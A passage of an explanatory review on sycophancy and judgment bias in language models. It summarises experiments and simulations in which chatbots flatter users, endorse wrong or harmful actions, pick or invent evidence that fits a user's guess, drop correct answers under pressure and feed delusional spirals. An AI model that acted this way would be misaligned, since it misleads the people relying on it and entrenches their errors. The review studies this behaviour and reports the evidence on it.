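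Confirmation bias affects which evidence a model looks for, so it needs a different kind of test. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted a rule-guessing task from a 1960 experiment on people. A model first sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule. Then, for up to 45 turns, it guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers, and learns whether they fit. A model that proposes only numbers that fit its current guess may never discover that the real rule is broader.

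The eleven models, none from 2026, found the rule in 6 to 73% of games. Models that more often tried numbers contradicting their guess tended to find it more often. Longer reasoning helped, though not by making models look harder for counterexamples. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B found the rule in 33% of games and tried one contradicting set of numbers for every two that fit its guess. With reasoning on, it found the rule in 41% of games but tried only one contradicting set for every seven that fit.

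Jhaveri and colleagues then used two prompts based on methods that had helped people. One asked the model to build a new set of numbers that was opposite to the last one in some respect. The other asked it to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. The paper reports that such prompts raised success from 42% to 56% on average, but the figures for individual models show that this average holds only for those that reason before answering:

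| Prompt | Average success without reasoning | Average success with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 19% | 42% |
| Build an opposite | 25% | 55% |
| Look for two rules | 13% | 57% |

The team also trained models to imitate the behaviour these prompts produced. The trained models showed less confirmation bias on a different discovery task and became better at correcting their own wrong answers in mathematics. This is direct evidence that tuning can weaken a judgment bias when the training examples show a better habit. Training on approval might not have produced the same habit, because raters who see only a final answer have no reason to reward the failed guesses that led to it.

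### What a biased model means for its users

A high bias score does not always mean bad decisions. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that mental shortcuts often work well for people, so anyone removing a bias from a model has to decide which shortcuts to keep. Omission bias, for example, can reflect the common belief that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone with that view could refuse both to order the deer's death and to prevent it without contradicting themselves. It is harder to defend a model that changes its advice because the word "yes" came second.

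The tests also can't show whether users become more biased. Maier told Dolan that his team had examined only the advice, and that how much it sways people is an open question. The effect would depend on what a user was already inclined to do. A nurse who would rather not report a dangerous colleague might take a recommendation to do nothing as permission, while a man about to resign in anger might get a useful reason to wait. The same bias in the model would reinforce the nurse's error and correct the man's, so a study that averaged their results could find no effect.

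A model's own bias also differs from sycophancy. Most of these tasks leave out the user's opinion, so the model has no opinion to agree with. A model that says no to both "Should I tell her?" and "Should I keep it from her?" will contradict whichever plan the user proposes, whereas a sycophantic model would support either. Both tendencies may be present in a real conversation, and which one determines the answer could depend on how clearly users reveal what they want to hear.

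Users would have trouble noticing the inconsistency because each sees only one answer to one wording, and that answer may be well argued. Maier mentions another study in which people rated language models' advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than an expert ethicist's. Someone making an important decision can ask again in a new conversation, with the wording reversed or the options reordered. When a company uses a model to rank job applicants, perhaps nobody will think to do this, and an applicant could lose a place because of her position in the list.

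## A rule-guessing experiment on confirmation bias

The number game that Jhaveri and colleagues gave to language models was originally an experiment on people. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had people play it again, but with a chatbot supplying the evidence. They asked whether examples chosen to fit a person's guess would make that person more confident in it without bringing them closer to the truth. Their experiment recorded what users believed at the start and at the end, unlike the tests of models' own biases.

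### Wason's number game

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a rule he had in mind. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and Wason told them whether each set fit. He asked them to name the rule only when they felt highly confident. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up in twos and tried sets such as 8-10-12, which fit. But any three increasing numbers fit the rule, so trying 1-2-50 would have shown that their guess was too narrow.

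The six students who named the right rule at their first attempt had tried eight sets on average, and usually more of these contradicted their reasoning than agreed with it. The 22 who first named a wrong rule had tried fewer than four on average, and most of those agreed with their reasoning.

Psychologists long cited this as a clear case of confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the students were using a *positive test strategy*, which means checking cases where you expect the answer to be yes. This differs from avoiding contrary evidence, because the answer can still be no. For example, if the guess is "goes up in twos" but the rule is "consecutive even numbers", then 1-3-5 is a positive test, and getting a no refutes the guess. Testing sets that don't go up in twos would never reveal the mistake,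 because none of them fit the real rule either. Wason had designed his game so that the obvious guesses were narrower than the rule, the only arrangement in which positive tests can never expose a wrong guess.

Outside the laboratory, positive tests are often the better choice because people usually investigate rare things. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 have a disease, and a doctor's theory about who gets it picks out 100 people, 50 of them correctly. If she examines someone her theory picks out, she has a 50% chance of finding a counterexample. If she examines one of the other 9,900, her chance is about 0.5%, since only 50 of them are ill. In general, when the theory and the truth each cover a share p of all cases, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely as a negative one to expose an error, which is 99 times in this example.

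### How fitting examples mislead a rational user

Batista and Griffiths's argument holds even if the user is unbiased. In their setup, a user has seen some evidence, d₀, and gives each possible explanation h a probability p(h | d₀). She tells the chatbot one explanation, h\*, picked with probability equal to her belief in it. An impartial chatbot would ignore h\* and return an example from the world. With enough such examples, a user who updates by Bayes' rule would settle on the true explanation, if it was among those she had considered.

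A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its example, d₁, from p(d | h\*), the examples one would expect to see if h\* were true. The user doesn't know this. She treats d₁ as independent evidence and updates in the ordinary way:

new belief in h = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) × p(h′ | d₀)

The sum in the denominator runs over every explanation h′ and is the total probability she assigned to seeing d₁. Across many such users, the chance that one of them receives d₁ is Σ p(d₁ | h\*) × p(h\* | d₀), which is the same sum. To average the users' new beliefs, we weight each one by this chance, and the two sums cancel. Adding up p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) over all possible examples then leaves p(h | d₀), the belief they started with. The population's average belief therefore hasn't changed, and the same holds after any number of rounds.

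Individual beliefs do change. Suppose a gardener thinks a new plant food is equally likely to harm roses or not. If it does, 80% of growers' reports will mention curled leaves, and if it doesn't, 20% will. She tells the chatbot she suspects harm, and it gives her three reports that all mention curled leaves. Each report multiplies the odds of harm by 80/20, or 4, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 64:1 and her belief that the food is harmful rises from 50% to about 98%.

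Suppose 1,000 gardeners each start with even odds that the plant food is harmful, which in this invented case it is. Half tell the chatbot that they suspect harm, the other half say that they don't, and each gardener gets three reports.

| Belief after three reports | Reports drawn from each gardener's guess | Reports drawn from the world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98% sure of harm | 260 gardeners | 512 gardeners |
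| 80% sure of harm | 240 | 384 |
| 80% sure of no harm | 240 | 96 |
| 98% sure of no harm | 260 | 8 |
| Average belief in harm | 50% | 83% |

In both columns, gardeners are on average 90% sure of the view they favour. This confidence is justified when the reports come from the world, because 90% of gardeners then favour the right view, but only half do when the reports come from their own guesses.

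The result about the average depends on users choosing what to say in proportion to their beliefs. If all the gardeners began 60% sure of harm and therefore all mentioned harm, a single report drawn from that guess would raise their average belief to 74%, whether or not the plant food was harmful. Users who always state their favourite explanation would, on average, become more confident in it even if it was false.

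### The experiment with GPT-5.1

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online to play against GPT-5.1-Chat, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The first set was again 2-4-6, but the rule was now "all three numbers must be even". Participants named a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The chatbot then showed them another set and they answered again, for three rounds in all, so they saw only two sets from the chatbot before their final answer.

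The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the chatbot. The confirming version chose sets that fit both the participant's guess and the real rule, such as 8-10-12 for "goes up in twos". The disconfirming version chose sets that fit the rule but not the guess, such as 2-8-14. Another version took sets from a prepared list of random even numbers. The agreeable version had instructions to praise the participant's thinking but none about which numbers to choose. The default version had instructions only to run the game.

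| Version of the chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to third round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sets | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | 11.8% | between −56.8 and +9.5 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as people with the default chatbot. They also did better than the disconfirming group, probably because a set such as 2-8-14 rules out "goes up in twos" but still fits "increasing even numbers", while a random set such as 40-8-22 rules out both. This fits the theory that users learn from examples that represent the world, which neither the default chatbot nor one that always contradicts them provides.

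The group given random sets must have started with an average confidence of at least 57 after seeing only 2-4-6, because its ratings later fell so far and ratings can't go below zero. If the default group started at a similar level, it finished above 60, although only about 6% of its members were right. Most of that overconfidence was there before the chatbot gave any examples. The default chatbot added a little to it, and the random sets removed most of it.

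### Weak points in the evidence

The evidence for an effect on confidence is much stronger than the evidence for an effect on discovery. Confidence changes in the confirming and disconfirming groups differed by 30 points, and by 26 points among people who never found the rule. In the confirming group, 8.4% of people found the rule, compared with 14.1% in the disconfirming group, but this difference was not statistically significant. With the default chatbot, 5.9% found it, which is about six people in a group of roughly 100. That rate differed significantly from the disconfirming group's only on a one-sided test, which Batista and Griffiths had planned in advance (p = 0.043).

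Batista and Griffiths also report that discovery rates with the default and confirming chatbots (5.9% and 8.4%) were statistically equivalent. They counted differences of up to 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is a generous margin for rates this low. The margin is larger than the 8.2-point gap between the default and disconfirming groups, which they treat as a real difference.

Drop-out was also uneven. In the random group, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. People who found the random sets confusing may have left, which would make those who stayed look more successful. But this can't explain the main result, because if another 16% of the random group had stayed and all failed, the discovery rate would still have been about 25%.

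The reason the default chatbot did so badly is less clear. Batista and Griffiths call its behaviour sycophantic, but it may just have picked obvious numbers. After 2-4-6, the most obvious next set is 8-10-12, which also confirms the most popular guesses. The 2-4-6 game is also famous, and Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, built a version with categories of words instead of numbers, partly because the original is very likely in language models' training data.

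Models often choose confirming examples even when they have no user to please. Under ordinary instructions, every model that Jhaveri and colleagues tested proposed more sets that fit its own guess than contradicted it. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' word game, models without a separate reasoning stage used positive tests 66 to 82% of the time. But GPT-5.2-Chat, a close successor to the model in the experiment, did so only 27% of the time, so a general habit of positive testing may not explain the default chatbot's choices. Guessing a rule also differs from showing examples to someone else who is guessing.

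An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the default chatbot another participant's guess, or no guess. If it still offered 8-10-12, it would not be responding to what the user believed. The results for the agreeable chatbot suggest that praise matters less than the choice of examples. It praised people's guesses, yet its users found the rule at least as often as users of the default chatbot.

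The experiment also can't show that training on approval caused any of this, because all five versions used the same trained model and differed only in their instructions. Batista and Griffiths list RLHF as one of several possible causes. The model might have taken a request for help as a request to check the guess, or continued the conversation in the most coherent way.

### What happens without a chatbot

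The experiment had no group that played alone, so it can't show whether people did worse with the default chatbot than they would have on their own. Wason's students are a poor comparison because they had a different rule, could propose as many sets as they liked, and were sometimes told "no". Batista and Griffiths's participants saw only sets that fit the rule, so someone who thought the rule was "goes up in twos" couldn't try 1-3-5 and see it fail.

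*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include people who made decisions without a chatbot. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a pool of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how far to revise a belief after new evidence. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or had no conversation, before making their final choice.

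The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet compared with no conversation, talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, only about one in ten predicted a convergence this large, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

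These results limit how far Batista and Griffiths's theory applies, because it assumes that everything the chatbot supplies comes from the user's guess. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones, so almost two in five arguments still opposed the user's view. Many of those may have been new to the user. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the pull towards the middle was weaker, and choices no longer differed reliably from those of people working alone. Selective evidence therefore had the effect the theory predicts, but with the ordinary chatbot the useful information outweighed it.

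People who used the ordinary chatbot also became more confident that they had chosen well, both on tasks with a right answer and on matters of preference. Some of the added confidence on tasks with a right answer was justified, because their accuracy also improved. In the number game, people who used the default chatbot became more confident even though hardly anyone found the rule.

### Spirals in simulated conversations

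After weeks of talking to a chatbot, a few people have become convinced of something outlandish, such as that they had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) cite a support group that had documented almost 300 such cases. To test whether a chatbot's agreement alone could cause these delusions, they simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a user who reasons perfectly from her beliefs about it.

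In the simulation, vaccines are safe, but the user is unsure whether they are. In each round she voices an opinion, with a probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of favouring the truth. When it replies impartially, it reports one of the two at random. When it replies sycophantically, it claims whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to invent the evidence. The researchers varied how often the chatbot replied sycophantically and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting.

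A user who assumes that every reply is impartial multiplies the odds of danger by 60/40, or 1.5, when a reply favours danger, and divides them by 1.5 when a reply favours safety. Starting from even odds, she becomes 99% sure, falsely, of danger once she has heard 12 more replies for danger than for safety. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It became significantly more common when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and happened in half the conversations when all replies were. The other half ended in certainty about the truth, so the average belief was still 50%, as Batista and Griffiths's derivation predicts.

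Banning invented evidence reduced the risk but did not remove it, because a sycophantic chatbot that can report only true evidence still chooses which piece to report. Each piece has a 40% chance of favouring the falsehood, so the chance that at least one of the two pieces does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. As long as the user keeps voicing the false belief, she hears more true facts for it than against it. With ten pieces to choose from, the chance that at least one favours the falsehood would be over 99%, and a real chatbot can draw on far more than ten facts about vaccines.

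*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) looked for this kind of feedback in real chatbot conversations with people who had developed delusions. About 15% of the users' messages and about 29% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fit the messages much better than one in which only users influenced chatbots, which supports the idea of a loop. However, because the study included only people who had developed delusions, it can't be used to estimate how often agreement leads to delusion.

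### Whether knowing about the bias protects people

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic but not how often. She estimated this from its replies and discounted them to match. She was much less likely to end up deluded than an unsuspecting user, but when 10 to 50% of replies were sycophantic, her risk was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the sycophancy became so obvious that her risk fell again. She found sycophancy harder to detect when the chatbot could only select true evidence than when it could make things up, because careful selection gave her fewer signs of it.

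A user who understands how the chatbot works, starts from even odds and updates correctly will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. For a user who suspects nothing, the rate can reach 50%. So in this model, understanding the chatbot protects users very well, but Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tiny rate affects many people when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

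Real people know less than this simulated user about how a chatbot selects its evidence, and they may not use what they know. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. But real people can ask a friend or look something up, while the simulated user hears only from the chatbot. Real people can also be stubborn. Someone who ignores chatbots altogether would learn nothing from them, but would resist better than the ideal user, which Chandra and colleagues present as an upper limit on how well people could resist.

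In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 participants discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same warning with a sentence about its harm to relationships and wellbeing. Both banners slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, but neither reliably changed how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

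The title somewhat overstates the data. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations would be worth having. Testing two warnings on two outcomes gave four results, only one of which is precise enough to rule out a benefit of that size. The warnings may have helped a little, but they clearly gave people much less protection than the simulated user had.

One reason may be that a general warning doesn't tell people which replies to discount. Batista and Griffiths's derivation suggests a more specific precaution, asking for evidence before revealing a guess. A chatbot can't draw its examples from a belief the user hasn't stated, unless the wording of the question or a saved conversation reveals it. The random sets in their experiment come closest to testing this, because those numbers did not depend on what the participant had said.

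## Experiments on personal conflicts and political opinions

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister can hardly hide her own view of it, whereas a player in the number game could keep her guess to herself. The chatbot also gets only her version of events. An agreeable answer could therefore strengthen self-serving judgment or, on political questions, make people surer of what they already think. Two research groups tested these possibilities on about 5,700 people in total.

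### How often models approve of what users do

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models approved of something a user had done or planned to do. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Another language model classified each answer as explicitly affirming the user's action, explicitly not affirming it, or taking no clear side. The *action endorsement rate* is the share of affirming answers among those that took a clear side.

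| Prompts | Number | Human endorsement rate | Average for the models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 88% |
| Reddit posts whose authors readers had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful actions, such as faking a supervisor's signature | 6,560 | no comparison | 47% |

The best-known result, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, is easy to misread. An increase of 49% on the human rate of 39% would give only 58%. But Cheng and colleagues label each model's result with its difference from the human rate, so the 49 seems to be in percentage points, which gives the 88% in the table. (Their detailed results say 48.)

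Most answers took no clear side. On the harmful actions, the median model took a clear side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements. If it endorsed the action in 47% of those answers, it explicitly approved of about one in ten of all the statements. In an earlier preprint under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that models were still highly sycophantic when implicit approval also counted.

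The Reddit posts came from "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. The human rate is 0% because the researchers chose only posts where readers had voted that the poster was at fault. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a post by someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said the person was not in the wrong and praised their intention to clean up.

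Reddit votes don't settle who was right, and the voters too have read only one side of the story. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the votes may reflect the norms of a particular community, but they got similar results when they used the judgments of paid crowdworkers.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used a test that depends less on any verdict. It presented 1,591 conflicts, each written from both sides, and counted how often a model told both parties that they were not at fault. GPT-5.4-mini, a recent OpenAI model, did so in 24.6% of conflicts without special instructions, 19.4% when told to put accuracy before agreement, and 62.7% when told to put agreement first. Telling both parties this is not always a mistake, since sometimes neither is at fault. But the conflicts were the same each time, so the rise from 19.4% to 62.7% can only come from the instructions.

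### Effects on people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The preprint covered two of them, with 1,604 people. In two experiments, participants imagined being a person in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. The forum's readers had judged that person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the person's side. Participants didn't know the readers' judgment. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

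In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it in eight exchanges with an approving or a disapproving chatbot. The researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, to leave room for participants to change their minds and to avoid distressing them.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
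| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own quarrels, but a single conversation still made a one-point difference to how far people thought they were in the right. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval.

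A warm tone made no significant difference to how participants judged the conflict. Neither did labelling the reply as written by a person or by AI, although participants trusted it more when they thought a person had written it. The effect of the approval was stronger among participants who considered the adviser objective. Many participants described the approving chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they may not have seen any reason to discount the approval.

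Nobody knew who was in the right in the 800 real conflicts. But each person was randomly assigned a chatbot, so the two groups should have had equally good cases on average. The one-point difference between the groups therefore came from the chatbots, and at least one group must have misjudged its conflicts.

### Approval compared with disapproval or neutrality

It's harder to say which group misjudged, because the published comparison covers only ratings after the chat. In the live conversations, people rated how far they were in the right at about 5.2 on average after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. If both groups would have given 5.2 before the chat, the approving chatbot left their self-serving judgment unchanged and the disapproving one reduced it. If they would have given 4.2, the approving chatbot amplified it.

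Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies for comparison, but people often took them as approval. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. For the neutral chatbot, a language model wrote a reply without being told to take a position, and a second step removed any remaining words of validation. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict with the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral one, and were no worse at considering the other person's perspective.

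This suggests that disapproval may have produced much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found. The evidence is indirect, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, and some people may also have taken the neutral chatbot's restraint as approval. If disapproval did produce much of the difference, the main harm of an approving assistant is that a person who has behaved badly misses a correction that a frank friend might have given.

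### Political opinions and self-ratings

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political attitudes with 3,285 people, four language models and four topics, including gun rights and abortion. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first stated their position, such as how much they supported gun control, and how certain they were. They then talked to a randomly assigned chatbot. Some chatbots validated people's views and others challenged them.

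Brief conversations with a validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme (further from the middle of the scale) and made people more certain of them. Talking to a challenging chatbot reduced both extremity and certainty. People who talked to a validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on people's attitudes, while models instructed to agree or disagree sometimes shifted them. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* notes that the study was a preprint, not yet peer-reviewed.

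The added certainty was not necessarily overconfidence, because political questions often have no agreed correct answer and someone who has just learned relevant facts may have good reason to feel surer. The self-ratings are a clearer case of overconfidence, because a chatbot's agreement with someone about gun control is not evidence that she is more empathetic than other people.

Rathje and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of what the chatbots said from the effect of how they said it. A one-sided choice of facts explained why attitudes became more extreme and certain, while validation explained why people enjoyed the conversations. Similarly, in Conlon and Schwardmann's decision tasks, the share of arguments that supported a person's first leaning best predicted the chatbot's effect on the choice, and flattery predicted it least well.

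If people rate answers mainly by how much they enjoy them, training on those ratings would reward validation directly. It would reward one-sided evidence only to the extent that such evidence appears in the same answers as validation. An assistant could acknowledge why gun control matters to someone and then give the best evidence on both sides. None of these experiments tested whether people would rate that answer as highly as one that simply agreed with them.

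Naveed and Fain looked for effects on opinion with a newer model and less heated topics. They had 200 people discuss stricter moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each participant talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary one, one told to be objective, one told to be mildly sycophantic and one told to be strongly sycophantic. Separately, they measured how often each version still answered factual questions correctly after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

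| Version | Correct after pressure | Discussions that made opinions more extreme | Discussions that lowered confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The strongly sycophantic version gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure, but it did not make opinions more extreme more often than the ordinary version did. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. They became more confident on average, and this change did not differ significantly between versions either. People lost confidence more often with the objective version than with the ordinary one, but the overall difference in such losses across the four versions fell just short of significance after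 correction for multiple tests. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed moderate effects on opinion.

### How users' preferences could shape the next model

Cheng and colleagues see a risk of a feedback loop. In their experiments, people rated approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, trusted the approving chatbots more, and said they were 13% more likely to return to them for similar advice. Rathje and colleagues, who worry that AI may create "echo chambers", also found that people preferred validating chatbots, chose them over challenging ones, and considered them unbiased. If users' ratings are part of the training reward, approving answers will tend to score higher and become more common. People who enjoy such answers may then return, and their new ratings could shape the next version of the model.

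Ibrahim and colleagues tested the preference more directly by having 500 people describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. These participants were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice, but they were more likely to say it understood them best.

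The Bradley-Terry formula can illustrate the possible effect of such a preference. If the other two chatbots were equally popular, with 22.7% each, the formula predicts that about 71% of people would pick the sycophantic chatbot when choosing between it and one of the others. That is close to the 70% in the earlier worked example, where moderate training raised the rate of agreement from 30% to 50%. This is only an illustration, because choosing between chatbots is different from rating a single answer.

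None of these studies trained a model on participants' ratings, so a feedback loop between user ratings and model agreement is an inference. That inference also depends on which chatbots people compare. Commercial assistants already agree with users a good deal, and the evidence that users want even more agreement is weak.

On a five-point scale, Naveed and Fain's participants were 0.64 points less satisfied with the objective version than with the ordinary one and trusted it 0.52 points less. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference was only marginally significant. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already provide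 about as much validation as users want.

If so, training on approval would make it hard for a developer to offer a franker assistant, but it would not necessarily make assistants increasingly sycophantic. Results from other models are consistent with this. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model gave, on average, more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no clear increase in this imbalance since 2024.

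Averages may not settle the matter, though. The withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that a company can make a model too flattering, and the simulation by Williams and colleagues shows that a model can learn to flatter a small group of users while treating everyone else normally. Naveed and Fain also don't know whether people disliked the objective version because it disagreed with them or only because of how it expressed the disagreement. If the problem was only how it disagreed, a more tactful assistant could keep users' approval without being less truthful.

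### Instructions in place of training

Researchers set up the sycophantic chatbots in these experiments to agree with users, so their effects might show little about assistants shaped by ordinary training. To address this, Cheng and colleagues checked that the chatbot in their live conversations approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

Ordinary assistants also adapt to political opinions without being told to. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, had language models play users with different political outlooks who never stated their ideology. In conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, both assistants changed how much they agreed, and even how confident they were in the same facts, to suit the user. They moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations. Since the users were simulated, the audit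 can't show whether real people would have become more extreme.

Conlon and Schwardmann studied real people, and their ordinary chatbot brought opposing choices closer together. But most of their tasks were economic decisions, and they caution that sycophancy may do more harm where someone's identity or self-image is at stake, as in a quarrel with a sister or, for many people, the issue of abortion. Both sets of results may therefore be accurate for the topics they cover.

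Like the number game, the experiments on conflicts and politics varied only a model's instructions or replies, so they are better evidence about the effects of sycophancy than about its cause. To test the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign people to talk to a version of the same model from either before or after preference training.

### Three weeks of advice

Cheng and colleagues measured the effects immediately after a single reply or conversation. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* also notes that they studied only brief interactions. The effects might fade within a day or build up as someone returns with more problems.

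Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks in 2026. Participants assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, while a fourth group used no chatbot. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot were no more likely than the neutral group to rate themselves above the average person, so this comparison did not reproduce the inflated self-ratings that Rathje and colleagues found. There was weak evidence, however, that they rated themselves more favourably than particular people in their lives. They were as willing as the neutral group to accept that they might be wrong (intellectual humility). They felt surer of their views than people who used the challenging chatbot, but not significantly surer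 than the neutral group, and their certainty did not grow over the three weeks.

The effects on relationships were clearer. Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, and by the end they were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with others.

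In a separate experiment with 592 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot left people feeling that they had already talked about their problem enough. They also expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand. Both effects were small, but they suggest that such chatbots could indirectly leave a bias uncorrected, because people may stop consulting a friend who would have told them to apologise. Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure whether people missed such corrections.

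Three weeks is also short compared with how long people use these products. Unlike some current assistants, the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so they could not draw on what a person had said the week before.

### When taking someone's side is justified

Someone who blames herself for a colleague's outburst may be judging herself too harshly, and a reply that takes her side would then correct a mistake. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". They count such replies as sycophantic because they validate the user even while contradicting what she wrote, but whether the validation is unwarranted depends on what she did.

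An endorsement rate can't distinguish these cases without some independent judgment of the user's behaviour. Cheng and colleagues accept that approval may not always be harmful when users ask for general advice. The Reddit posts are better evidence of excessive approval because readers had judged the poster's behaviour, but they include only people found at fault. A fairer experiment would add people whom readers had cleared but who still felt guilty. A good adviser should make those people feel more in the right and the people found at fault feel less so, while a sycophantic one would reassure both groups.

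People also want comfort for its own sake. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked people what mattered in a conversation about a personal problem, they valued understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI system. In a separate experiment, the sycophantic chatbot provided more understanding and reassurance than the neutral one, but did no better at providing useful information or practical advice.

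A reply can be both comforting and frank. In the experiment where Cheng and colleagues varied the tone, some people read a disapproving reply in warm, informal language and others read one in a machine-like style. The warm tone did not significantly weaken the criticism's effect on how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

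## Conversations that correct mistaken beliefs

In the experiments on personal conflicts, people who talked to a critical chatbot ended up less sure that they were in the right than people who talked to an approving one. A chatbot that disagrees can also change beliefs about the world, including belief in conspiracy theories, which psychologists had commonly considered almost impossible to change by argument because it satisfies a need, such as for certainty or control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had rarely met a good answer to their own reasons. Someone who has read about the Kennedy assassination for years can out-argue most sceptics, and a general leaflet may never mention the evidence that convinced him, but a language model can respond to that specific evidence.

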